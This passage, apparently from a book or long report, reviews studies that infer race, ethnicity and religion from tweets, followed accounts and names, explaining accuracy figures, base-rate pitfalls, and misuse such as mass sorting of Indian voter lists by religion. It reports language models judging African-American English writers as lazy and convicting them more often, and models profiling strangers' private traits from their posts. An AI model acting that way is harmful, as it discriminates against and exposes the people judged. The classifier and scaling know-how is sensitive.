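Single words did almost as well as all the text features together. They capture particular spellings and names that the clusters group with other words. Among the strongest words for African American users were "bout", "naw" and "trayvon", after Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom a neighbourhood-watch volunteer shot dead in Florida in 2012. Among the strongest for White users were "of", "great" and "seriously". The classifier therefore treats ordinary standard English as mild evidence that the writer is White.

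A cluster of slang spellings had a correlation of 0.28 with being African American, while the best cluster for White users, made up of words for time such as "years" and "minutes", had one of 0.12. For Latino and Asian users, many of the useful clusters consisted of Spanish words or words from Asian languages, which don't help identify a Latino or Asian American who posts only in English.

Surnames fill part of this gap. About two thirds of the users had a surname from the census list in the name field of their account. The best surname feature came from NamePrism, a service that estimates ethnicity from a name's spelling. For Latinos, this feature alone predicted better than all the text features, and adding it to the text features raised the AUC from 0.710 to 0.781. For African Americans, it raised the AUC by only 0.014, presumably because so many share surnames with White Americans.

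### An accuracy of 83.7%

The researchers also made one classifier choose among all four groups. Using single words from thousands of tweets per person, it was right for 83.7% of the 3,937 users. Labeling everyone White would have been right for 80.8%, or about 110 fewer people.

The F1 score, averaged over the four groups, shows the classifier's gain better than accuracy does. It was 0.223 for labeling everyone White and 0.485 for the classifier. Accuracy can also be higher for a less useful method. Predicting the most common group among people with the user's surname was right 80.4% of the time, slightly less often than labeling everyone White, but its F1 was higher, at 0.372, because it correctly identified some minority users.

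Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar repeated users from the smaller groups until all four groups were the same size, to remove the advantage of guessing "White". Random guessing is then right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 55.5% of the time from words and 61.7% with surnames added.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested their classifiers on the same survey respondents and reported how many members of each group were classified correctly. The first row of the table shows a classifier trained on labels from outside annotators. The second shows one trained on those labels plus users whose profiles contained phrases such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy". Only 7,756 of the Latino users found this way were still available, so the researchers took 7,756 users from each group.

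| Training data | White | Black | Latino | Asian | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 95.1% | 49.8% | 0.9% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Annotators' labels and profile self-descriptions | 81.1% | 68.7% | 20.1% | 30.1% | 74.6% |

The classifier in the second row is more useful for studying minorities, though it is nearly nine points less accurate overall. Neither classifier is much use for Latinos. The researchers' best result on groups of equal size came from a small neural language model, which placed only about a quarter of Latinos correctly and spread the rest over the other three groups, close to what random guessing would do.

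### From 0.97 to 0.56

The highest score in the 2018 study was measured on its least reliable labels. Blodgett and colleagues had released millions of tweets, each with four probabilities derived from the ethnic make-up of the author's neighbourhood. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar used them to label 26,009 users, nearly seven times as many as in their own survey, and trained a classifier on those users' words. Its average AUC was 0.97 on other users from the same collection. On survey participants, who had stated their race, the AUC was 0.729 for African Americans, 0.645 for White users, 0.579 for Latinos and 0.560 for Asians.

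Much of the drop comes from the way the tweets got their probabilities. Blodgett and colleagues assumed that every tweet mixes four vocabularies, one for each census category. Their program starts from the make-up of the author's neighbourhood, shifts the mixture according to the words in the tweet, and uses the shifted mixtures to refine the vocabularies, repeating these steps many times. Because the final probabilities already depend on the words, a classifier that predicts them from the same words partly recovers the first program's rule, and an AUC of 0.97 largely measures agreement between two programs. The AUC was also higher because Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar labelled a user only if more than half of the person's tweets had a probability above 0.8 for one group, which left the clearest cases.

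Blodgett and colleagues noticed that the "Asian" vocabulary had filled up with Spanish and other foreign words. Users' reliance on it had a correlation of only 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhood, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three vocabularies. They called it a background category and worked only with the tweets that matched Black or White neighbourhoods.

Blodgett and colleagues wanted a collection of tweets in African-American English because existing software for identifying a text's language or parsing its grammar did worse on the dialect, and the method worked for that purpose. The spelling "sholl" (sure) was about 1,800 times as likely in the African-American vocabulary as in the others, and constructions like "I be tripping" were 12 times as common in the matching tweets. The dialect does carry some information about race. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained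 on 50 million single tweets instead and averaged the scores for each person, the AUC was 0.802 for African Americans in the survey but still only 0.614 for Asians.

Training on annotators' labels led to a similar drop. A classifier trained on accounts labeled by Mohammady and Culotta's annotators had an AUC for Latinos of 0.912 within that set and 0.603 in the survey.

### Who is misclassified most

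Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar checked whether some African Americans were easier to recognise than others. They trained separate classifiers on groups such as men, women, younger users and older users, with the same number of users and the same share of African Americans in each.

| | AUC | | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.858 | Men | 0.772 |
| Under 26 | 0.878 | Over 26 | 0.759 |
| Income under $40,000 | 0.853 | Income over $40,000 | 0.770 |
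| High school or less | 0.819 | More than high school | 0.802 |

Earlier research found that people with lower incomes and less education use the dialect more, and the income result fits that. Earlier research also linked the dialect to men, yet the classifier did better on women. The samples are small (122 African American men, for instance), so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the results suggest that the classifier misclassifies older, better-paid Black men most often, and that a set of accounts it labels African American will be younger, poorer and more female than African Americans on Twitter overall.

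Inferring demographic traits from names also produces uneven errors. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) draws on a survey of people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. It compares the answers of 19,924 scholars with the guesses of four programs that infer gender from a name and four that infer race or ethnicity. Error rates varied with other demographic traits, so a study that relies on such programs can misclassify some kinds of people far more often than others. The programs can also fail on names that fit no familiar pattern. Three of the researchers behind *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of these methods, are trans and expect that the programs could not interpret their names.

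### What the four boxes leave out

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar left out 153 multiracial respondents, more than the 140 Asian respondents they kept. Ordinary accounts will include multiracial users, and the classifier must put each of them in one of its four groups. The published accuracy does not cover these cases.

"Asian" covers many peoples. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar include Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern people, but the census definition at the time counted people of Middle Eastern origin as White, so a respondent from a Lebanese family could reasonably have ticked either box. The words that indicate Asian users also have little in common. "Pho" is a Vietnamese soup, "seoul" is the capital of South Korea, and cricket is a sport popular in South Asia. With only 140 people to learn from, a classifier has at most a few dozen examples from each group.

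Many American surveys ask about Hispanic origin separately from race, so the same person can be both Black and Hispanic. Wood-Doughty and colleagues made their four groups, including Latino, mutually exclusive because they had no data to test anything finer. They also left out profiles that gave a country of origin, such as "Colombian" or "Chinese-American", and smaller groups such as Native Americans. Their classifiers are trained on people who describe themselves in census terms, which many Latinos and Asian Americans don't do.

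These categories also overlap with class. If poorer African Americans use the dialect more, a classifier that relies on it will partly detect income. Income is not the whole explanation, though. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar measured which clusters went with which group, they adjusted for age, gender, education and income and still found a correlation of 0.28 for slang spellings.

### Right totals from wrong labels

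Despite these errors, researchers have good reasons to estimate race. Some want to correct unrepresentative samples, since African Americans are over-represented on Twitter and minorities vote differently from White Americans. Public-health researchers who study mental illness through tweets need to know whether they are missing some groups. Others want to measure inequality where nobody has recorded race. For example, *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2022) reports that few large studies of racial disparities among academic authors exist because reliable information on their race is lacking.

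All of these uses concern groups, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar write that their models do not perform well enough for use on individuals. They restricted the data to academics and barred commercial use. They also point to Twitter's ban on targeting advertisements by race, a practice for which Facebook was already being criticized.

Researchers can correct a group total for wrong labels in the same way as for party, except that the two kinds of mistake now have different rates. Let *p* be the true share of a group, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The program flags a share *r* of the members and a share *f* of everyone else, so

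flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for *p* gives

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

If the recall is 0.6, the false-positive rate is 0.1 and the program flags 25% of accounts, the true share is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30. Among 1,000 accounts, the program finds 180 of the 300 members, misses 120 and wrongly flags 70 others. The corrected total of 300 is exactly right even though the program misclassifies 190 accounts.

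The contrast is greater when the group is small. A program with an AUC of 0.86, close to the result for African Americans from single words, can reach a recall of roughly 0.6 with a false-positive rate of 0.1. At those rates, it would flag 580 people in the 2018 survey sample, of whom 224 would be African American and 356 would not. About 61% of the people flagged would therefore be misclassified, yet the formula would still give the correct African American share of the sample, 9.5%.

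The formula is also least reliable for small groups. If the false-positive rate is 0.12 but the researcher believes it is 0.10, the estimate for a group with a true share of 30% becomes 33%. For a group with a true share of 4%, it becomes 7.8%, almost double. Because error rates vary between sets of users, estimating the share of a small minority requires a new sample of people who have stated their ethnicity.

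Comparing groups is harder than counting them. Suppose 30% of the members in the example and 10% of the others post about sleeping badly. The figure is 24% among the 250 flagged accounts and 13% among the remaining 750, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 11. Errors can also create a difference where none exists. If a classifier mainly finds young African Americans, anything that young people do more often will look like a difference between races. Wood-Doughty and colleagues warn that misclassification can produce an apparently significant difference, and that researchers must allow for this.

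They also defend publishing their tools. They argue that platform moderators could use them to find harassment of minorities, which is already widespread without the tools. This is a fair answer to the worry about abuse on the platform itself, but it doesn't address someone using the list elsewhere, for example to decide whom to question at a border, because no moderator would see that use.

### What newer models infer

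The usual way to estimate race in American records is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts from the ethnic make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts for that of the person's neighbourhood. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared this method with six large language models on voters in Florida and North Carolina who stated their race when they registered. With the groups balanced, the older method was right for 68.2% of voters and the best language model for up to 84.7%. Adding details such as party registration raised the latter figure to 86.7%.

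Language models need no census tables, so the method works in countries that have none. Dasanaike had models guess the caste category of people in Indian land records, and the models were right 74.0% of the time. Small models trained on the large models' answers also beat the older method and run on an ordinary computer at no cost. These tools help researchers measure caste discrimination, but they also help people who want to discriminate by caste.

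Accuracy still depends on who is in the sample. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash used names and cities to classify the race or ethnicity of 1,000 local elected officials in the United States with 90.4% accuracy. About 65% of them were White, and White names are easier to classify. The model may also have memorized information about some of the officials from news pages, although its modest lead over the older method suggests that this had little effect.

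Language models do much worse with posts alone. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to infer users' traits from the text of each of 10,000 posts, written by 1,000 people who had told the polling company YouGov their race. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about race 79% of the time, the same as always answering "White". It correctly identified 96% of the White users, 22% of the Hispanic ones, 17% of the Black ones and at most 3% of the Asian and mixed-race ones. The other two models, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined to answer for most posts.

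These posts averaged 92 characters, so the result is better evidence of how little one post contains than of what a model could infer from a whole account. Profiles sometimes help, but in *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), whether the author belonged to a minority remained unknown for 48.4% of the Twitter accounts. Two small language models read profile descriptions and sample posts, and an answer was accepted only when both agreed. None of these experiments repeats the 2018 test with a current model, using thousands of posts from people who had stated their race themselves.

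### Judging the dialect

A language model can treat people differently by race without naming a race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and judge the speaker. The study gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". It then measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts each model rated most likely for the writer.

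For the dialect version, the models favoured adjectives like "lazy" and "stupid". Psychologists have been asking Americans to pick adjectives for African Americans since 1933, and the models' adjectives were more negative than any recorded in those studies. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive words, such as "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and texts with random errors to test whether a general bias against non-standard English could explain the result, and found that it could not.

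The judgements carried over into hypothetical decisions. The models matched people who wrote in African-American English with less prestigious jobs. In trials where the only evidence was a single text by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African-American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When sentencing a first-degree murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African-American English and 22.8% for standard English. Larger models understood the dialect better but were no less prejudiced against it. Training on human ratings of the models' answers improved what they said about African Americans but did not change how they judged the dialect.

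The tweets were extreme examples of African-American English. As Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, the matched pairs come from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues, and their compilers kept only tweets that the program had rated as African-American English with 99.9% confidence. Paid workers then rewrote them in standard English. Many African Americans seldom or never write like the original tweets, so the average effect across all African Americans is probably smaller.

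Newer models are still biased against dialect. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to say the dialect version sounded professional. Whether a text sounds professional is partly a matter of social convention, but the models were also 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable, and 16 of the 19 were less likely to call the writer intelligent.

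The result reversed for names. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically White ones, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers have overcorrected the bias that is easiest to test for. An employer who checked a model only by swapping names on applications would conclude that it had no bias against Black applicants.

Kondapally and colleagues had three models, the newest being DeepSeek-V3, rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The gap in ratings between dialect and standard English was wider when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking candidates, than when it rated each separately. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Training a model to give both versions the same scores narrowed the gap for several traits when it rated tweets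 one at a time, but not reliably when it compared them directly.

How much this matters in practice probably depends on what other information the model has. For *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite complaints about American banks in 36 styles typical of different ages, regions, education levels and social classes, with instructions to keep the facts. Three systems, including GPT-5-mini, then chose a remedy for each complaint. Complaints in styles typical of older, better-educated and better-off people won money slightly more often, but no gap exceeded half a percentage point, and changes to the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect. Priest did not test African-American English, and rewriting by a language model may soften the differences between real writers. Still, the models could weigh the facts in these complaints, whereas in the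 invented trials they had only the defendant's way of writing.

Companies already use software to analyse job applicants' social-media posts, and Hofmann and colleagues name this as a place where dialect prejudice may be affecting decisions now. Bias can also reduce a post's readership when models choose which posts to show. In the experiment with the YouGov respondents, Pagan and colleagues gave the three models only the text of 100 posts and asked them to pick the best 10. All three chose fewer posts by Black authors than those authors' share of the posts would predict, with a shortfall of 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for topic, length and tone, the shortfall remained statistically significant only for Claude.

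## Religion: what classifiers in Singapore and the United States learned

Many believers write about their religion in words that few other people use. Someone who quotes the Psalms every Sunday, for example, is probably a Christian. But other Christians tweet for years without mentioning a church, and for them a classifier has to rely on indirect clues, such as their language or the accounts they follow. In 2014 two teams, one in Singapore and one in the United States, tried both kinds of evidence.

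### Malay words in Singapore

Nguyen and Lim (2014) describe *On predicting religion labels in microblogging networks* as the first attempt to predict the religion of Twitter users. They collected 111,767 users who gave Singapore as their location and searched the profiles for nine words, among them "church", "jesus", "mosque" and "allah". They read the matches and kept only people who clearly stated their religion, which left 581 Christians and 448 Muslims, less than 1% of the users. They had no category for Buddhists, Taoists or Hindus because too few stated their religion, although Buddhism is Singapore's largest religion.

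The classifier was a support vector machine, the type that Cohen and Ruths used for party. Instead of plain word counts, it used a value that is high for words that one user writes often and few others write at all:

value = log(1 + times the user wrote the word) × log(all users / users who wrote the word)

If a user has written "psalm" seven times, and 10 in 1,000 users have written it, the value is log 8 × log 100, or about 9.6 with natural logarithms. A word that everyone uses has a value of 0, because log 1 is 0.

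Nguyen and Lim also used the accounts that people follow, scoring each account by how strongly its followers leaned towards one religion, since many accounts are popular with both Christians and Muslims. They counted the labelled Christians and Muslims among an account's followers, added 1 to both counts and divided the larger by the smaller. A well-known pastor with 139 Christian followers and no Muslim ones scored 140. The newspaper *The Straits Times*, with 127 Christian and 66 Muslim followers, scored 1.9. For each user, they added the tweets of the 20 highest-scoring accounts that the person followed.

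| Information used (F1) | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own tweets | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Own tweets and those of 20 followed accounts | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All features, including who follows whom | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Calling all 1,029 people Christian would give an F1 of 0.72 for Christians and 0 for Muslims, so the classifier had learned a good deal. The results in the lower two rows may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have calculated the follower scores once, from all the labelled users. If so, a test user's own label helped decide which accounts counted as Christian or Muslim. One person hardly changes the score of a pastor with 139 labelled followers, but can change the score of an account with two.

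The ten most useful words for identifying Christians were all religious, such as "gospel", "corinthians" and "hillsong", an Australian church known for its music. For Muslims, six of the ten were religious, including "quran", "masjid" (mosque) and "terawih" (the evening prayers of Ramadan). The other four were everyday Malay words with no religious meaning: "pakai" (use or wear), "awak" (you), "pasal" (about) and "pulak", a particle that adds emphasis. Nguyen and Lim explain that these words were useful because most Muslims in Singapore are ethnically Malay and most Malays there are Muslim.

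The classifier therefore partly detects ethnicity. Nearly every Malay speaker in its training data must have been a declared Muslim, so it did not need to separate ethnicity from religion. It would still classify a Malay who has left Islam as Muslim, and it would miss a Muslim from an Indian family who tweets in English unless they mentioned religion. The weights would also fail abroad, for example in Indonesia, where "pakai" is just as common and more than 25 million Christians live.

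### The fifty highest scores

Nguyen and Lim next ran the classifier on the roughly 110,000 unlabeled users. They checked the 50 highest-scoring users for each religion by reading their tweets and profiles and looking at whom they followed, and found all 100 labels correct.

To check the classifier, the researchers chose the 50 clearest cases among some 110,000 people. The users with the highest scores are those who post about mosques and prayers all the time, and the researchers looked for the same signs when they checked them. A classifier can be right about all 50 and still do no better than guessing for someone in the middle of the ranking. If the researchers had instead drawn 50 people at random from everyone the classifier labelled Muslim, and all 50 had been Muslim, they could have been fairly confident that its precision was above 94%.

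Buddhists, Taoists and people without religion also fall in the middle of the ranking. The classifier was trained only on Christians and Muslims, so at its normal cut-off it would place each of them in one of those two groups. They are the majority in Singapore, but the F1 scores do not cover them and the check of the highest scores leaves them out. Nguyen and Lim call the result encouraging and leave a larger check for later work.

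### Six beliefs in the United States

The American study compared believers with people who had declared nothing, which is closer to searching a whole population. Chen, Weber and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2014), in *U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter*, searched profiles for keywords and found 225,496 American users who appeared to declare a belief: 202,563 Christians, 7,765 atheists, 6,077 Jews, 6,040 Muslims, 2,847 Buddhists and 204 Hindus. They added 25,344 "undeclared" users, whom they found by generating random account numbers, for a total of 250,840.

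They checked the keyword labels by reading 200 profiles from each group. On average 91% were right, but only 78% of the Jewish ones were. Most of the wrong matches came from people who mentioned Jews to attack them. Others were jokes, such as a user whose boss was "a Jewish Carpenter", meaning Jesus. The Hindu group included a journalist who had worked for an Indian newspaper called *The Hindu*. With about a fifth of the Jewish labels wrong, a classifier trained on them learns partly from hostile accounts, and is scored as correct when it labels such an account Jewish.

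To compare the groups fairly, Chen and colleagues cut each one to 204 users, the size of the Hindu group, and matched it with the same number of undeclared users. They trained one classifier on words and two-word phrases from users' tweets and another on the accounts those users followed.

| F1 | Atheists | Buddhists | Christians | Hindus | Jews | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From tweets | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
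| From accounts followed | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The first row corresponds to an accuracy of 66% to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 204 members in each group, differences of a few points between religions could easily be due to chance.

Most of the words that distinguished a group from the undeclared users were about its religion. Atheists stood out for "science" and "evidence", but also for "bible" and "christians", because they argue about religion. One of the strongest words for Hindus was "bjp", for the Bharatiya Janata Party, which won India's general election in 2014. The word suggests an interest in Indian politics, which an Indian Muslim or Christian in the United States may well share. The most frequent words were much the same in every group. Religion News Service's *Atheists tweet more often than Muslims, Jews, Christians, study shows* lists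 "love", "life", "work" and "happy" among them.

In the United States, the accounts people followed were better evidence of their religion than their tweets for all six groups, and the gain was largest for Muslims. In Singapore, tweets alone gave an F1 of 0.81 for Muslims. One likely reason for the difference is that American Muslims come from Arab, South Asian, African American and many other families and have no shared everyday language like Malay. But the Singapore test was also easier, since the classifier only had to tell Muslims from Christians.

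### One Muslim in a hundred

Half the people in each American test belonged to the group being identified. Only about 1% of the US population is Muslim, so the published scores don't directly show how well the classifiers would identify Muslims in the general population.

For Muslims, the tweet classifier had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.65. It therefore found 133 of the 204 Muslims and flagged about 184 people in all, 51 of whom were not Muslim. The false-positive rate was 51 out of 204 non-Muslims, or about 0.25.

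Now suppose someone runs the same classifier on 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are Muslim. It finds 65% of the Muslims, about 650 people. It also flags 25% of the other 99,000, about 24,500 people. Of the roughly 25,200 people on the list, 650 are Muslim, so the precision is 2.6%. As a formula, with *p* for the group's share of the population, *r* for the recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

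precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The classifier hasn't become worse, since a flagged person is still about 2.6 times as likely to be Muslim as a random user. But so few of these users are Muslim that a flagged person's chance of being Muslim is still very small. How much a better classifier would help depends mostly on its false-positive rate. The first two rows of the table use the study's rates, and the other rows use invented ones.

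| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, half Muslim | Muslims flagged of 1,000 | Others flagged of 99,000 | Precision, 1% Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.65 | 0.25 | 72% | 650 | 24,500 | 2.6% |
| Accounts followed | 0.84 | 0.21 | 80% | 840 | 20,800 | 3.9% |
| Invented | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Invented | 0.90 | 0.01 | 99% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| Invented | 0.90 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 900 | 99 | 90% |

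Even a classifier with 99% precision in a balanced test would produce a list on which more than half the people were not Muslim. If the classifier in the first row found every Muslim (a recall of 1) with the same false-positive rate, its precision would barely improve, to 3.9%.

Raising the cut-off would make the list shorter and more precise, as in Nguyen and Lim's top 50, but the list would then omit most Muslims. This test is also too small to measure how precise the list would be. A false-positive rate of 1% among 204 undeclared users is two people, and a rate of 0.1% is less than one. Measuring such low rates requires thousands of people outside the group. Chen and colleagues had 25,344 such people but used only 204 in each test.

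Estimating how many users are Muslim is hardly easier than identifying which ones are, because the correction used for race is least reliable for small groups. In this case, underestimating the false-positive rate by one percentage point would turn a true share of 1% into an estimate of 3.4%.

### Believers who never declare themselves

All of these figures come from people who state their religion in their profiles, which few people do. Chen and colleagues found that 1.34% of the random sample of American accounts declared Christianity and 0.04% declared Islam. About seven in ten American adults were Christian at the time, so if Twitter users resembled the rest of the country, only about one Christian user in fifty had declared their religion.

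The undeclared group must therefore have been mostly Christian. The Christian classifier was separating people who declared their faith from a group in which most people probably shared it, so many of its "false positives" may have been Christians. The same problem hardly affects the false-positive rate for Muslims, because only about one undeclared user in a hundred would have been Muslim. The recall for Muslims is more doubtful, because Chen and colleagues warn that their users are probably more religious than average or keener to share their beliefs. If the classifier found only 40% of Muslims who say less about their faith, which is plausible, its precision in a population of 100,000 would fall from 2.6% to 1.6%.

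Utah was the second most religious state in a survey by the polling company Gallup but among the least religious in the Twitter data, probably because most religious people there are Mormons and the researchers had not searched for words that Mormons use. Otherwise the method was reasonable for comparing states. The relative number of religious users in each state had a correlation of 0.79 with Gallup's figures. The Christian and Jewish shares of each state had correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 with a Pew Research Center survey, but for Muslims and Hindus the correlations were below 0.3.

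A believer who never writes about religion may still follow religious accounts. In the American data, users were far more likely to follow people of their own faith than chance would predict. But Chen and colleagues found that the most famous religious figures had an unusually large share of followers with no religion in their profile, so following the pope is weak evidence of being Catholic, and following a local priest is stronger evidence. Nguyen and Lim's follower score relies on the same difference.

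Researchers studying believers who don't mention their religion online have to ask them about it directly. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) asked 212 Indians, who also donated their ChatGPT conversations and their Google and YouTube histories. After the researchers removed the ChatGPT messages in which people explicitly described themselves, Meta's language model Llama 3.3 guessed each person's religion. The F1 score, averaged across religions and weighted by the size of each group, was 0.71 for ChatGPT conversations, 0.75 for Google searches and 0.83 for YouTube searches.

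These scores are less impressive than they look if four fifths of the participants were Hindu, as in India as a whole, because calling everyone Hindu would then also score 0.71. The YouTube figure is better evidence. Some of the clues behind it were direct, such as searches for how to perform Muslim prayers. For people who had not searched for anything religious, the model relied on proxies such as Pakistani rather than Indian television dramas, or Urdu rather than Hindi script. Indians associate Urdu, which uses an Arabic-based script, with Muslims, but many Indian Muslims write in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Malayalam. These proxies would miss them, just as the Malay words missed Muslims from other ethnic groups.

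### Religion from a name

In South Asia, a person's name is often better evidence of their religion than anything they write. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2023) explain in *It's All in the Name* that Muslim names mostly come from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while Hindu, Sikh, Jain and Buddhist names mostly come from Sanskrit and other Indian languages. The Indian government records everyone's religion in the census but publishes only totals, so researchers had been classifying names by hand.

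The older program for this task looked up each name in a reference list. It could classify fewer than two thirds of the test names because it failed on any name or spelling missing from the list. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi instead used short sequences of letters as features, so their classifiers could handle names that were not in the training data. They trained the classifiers on names and self-reported religions from a 2006 survey of more than 115,000 rural households, using two categories, Muslim and non-Muslim.

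Researchers measured how much each letter in a name contributed to a model's decisions. "F", "Q" and "Z" pointed to Muslim names, and so did "uddin", which means "of the faith" in Arabic. "P" and "V" pointed to non-Muslim names, because Classical Arabic lacks those sounds. "D" was neutral on its own but pointed to a Muslim name in "uddin" and a non-Muslim name in "dev", the Sanskrit for "god".

F1 was about 0.96 with a first and last name and about 0.85 with a first name only. Adding the name of a parent or spouse to the first name made up much of the difference. These scores are far higher than any from tweets, and the labels are self-reported. But the classifier detects the language a name comes from, which reflects the family's religion more than the person's beliefs. It works because, according to a Pew survey, 98% of Indians keep the religion they grew up in. It can't find converts to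 Christianity who keep their names, as they often do, and it classifies an atheist called Mohammed as Muslim.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the tool to count Muslim candidates in Indian elections from 1962 to 2021, covering about 72,000 candidates in national elections and 373,000 in state elections. The Muslim share of candidates for the national parliament rose along with the Muslim share of the population, but their share of the votes stagnated and their share of the winners fell. One possible explanation is that several Muslim candidates split the vote in the same constituency. Individual classification errors matter little here, because steady error rates would shift the estimates for every year without creating a decline, and there is no sign that only the winners' names became harder to classify.

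Social media names are harder to classify because people often give only one. *Bridging or Breaking* (Chaturvedi, Chaturvedi and Zheleva, 2024) used the tool to study polarization among 692,559 Indian Twitter users. On about a thousand names that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right for 84% of the Muslims and 86.5% of the others. If 14% of the users were Muslim, as in India as a whole, then in every 1,000 users it would correctly flag 118 Muslims and wrongly flag 116 other people, so about half of those flagged would not be Muslim. The real share of wrong flags is probably lower, since the test names were not a random sample and may include too many difficult ones. The researchers expect the errors to make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the polarization they measured is probably too low.

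A classifier can score well on the majority religion and still mislabel many people from minorities. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) uses a classifier trained on names from matrimonial data to infer the religion of Indian politicians. On 1,000 new names, its precision for Hindus was 96.3% and its recall was 98.2%. If 800 of those names were Hindu, it would have labelled about 30 of the other 200 (15%) as Hindu.

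Language models can now do the same without training data. Lebanon's voter rolls record each person's sect, so Dasanaike could test models on 3,500 Lebanese names, 500 from each of seven sects. Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified the correct sect for 64.3% of the names, compared with the 14% expected from guessing. It was right for 97.4% of the Armenian Orthodox, 86.4% of the Shia, 77.0% of the Maronite and 76.8% of the Sunni voters. It was right for only 45.2% of the Roman Orthodox and 12.2% of the Roman Catholic voters, possibly because their names resemble those of other Christian sects. The later *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* gives the overall figure as 66.5%. Gemini also estimated India's religious composition from voters' names, with an average error of 0.3 percentage points.

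### The same tool as a list

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi argue that their classifier would be of little help to people who want to harm Muslims. Indians can infer religion from a name, so a landlord or employer needs no algorithm, and local rioters can go through public name lists by hand. The government already has the census.

This argument is convincing for a landlord with one applicant, because in the researchers' tests two people who labelled 20,000 names agreed on 99.91% of them. It fails for larger lists. The classifiers process at least 50,000 names a second, so they could sort the 25 million rural households in the researchers' Uttar Pradesh data in under nine minutes. A group that could never have read that many names could then identify the Muslim households in a whole state, with their addresses where the public lists include them.

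Events in India in 2026 show what such a list could be used for. The Election Commission has been rechecking the voter rolls, an exercise called the Special Intensive Revision. *Uttarakhand SIR* (Kumar and Singh, 2026) reports numerous applications to remove Muslim voters in the state of Uttarakhand. Many of the listed applicants had links to the governing BJP, and some of them swore that other people had used their names and signatures without permission. *After Names Deleted From Voters' Roll in India, Muslims Face Detention* (Arab Times, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation that found Indian Muslims facing detention and deportation after deletions from the rolls. Neither account mentions a classifier. People can pick out Muslim voters from names alone, and software would let them do it faster and in more places.

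Outsiders also use name matching to check what officials are doing, because the Election Commission does not publish voter data by religion. *Hyderabad SIR flags 19.4 lakh voters for deletion* (Bishnu J, 2026) reports that two civil-society groups analysed the 1.94 million voters whom officials had marked for deletion in Hyderabad city and estimated that 40.7% had Muslim names. That figure alone is not evidence of bias, since about 43% of people in Hyderabad district were Muslim in the 2011 census. The reasons for deletion are more suggestive of bias, because officials had marked 19.8% of the Muslim-named voters as untraceable or absent, compared with 16% of the others. To find out whether officials treated Muslims differently, the groups would also have to match the names of voters who stayed on the roll.

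## Language models that profile strangers from their comments

The classifiers for party, ethnicity and religion each guessed one trait. A large language model can guess many at once, so anyone can give it a stranger's comments and ask for the person's age, job and home town. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of how well this works. Earlier research on privacy and language models had mostly examined whether a model repeats personal details from its training text, whereas Staab's team at ETH Zurich studied what a model can infer about someone from text a user gives it.

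### 520 Reddit profiles

The researchers drew 520 public Reddit profiles at random, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They used only comments from 381 subreddits where people are likely to reveal something about themselves. Nine models guessed eight traits (age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, current location and place of birth), which did not include religion, ethnicity or party.

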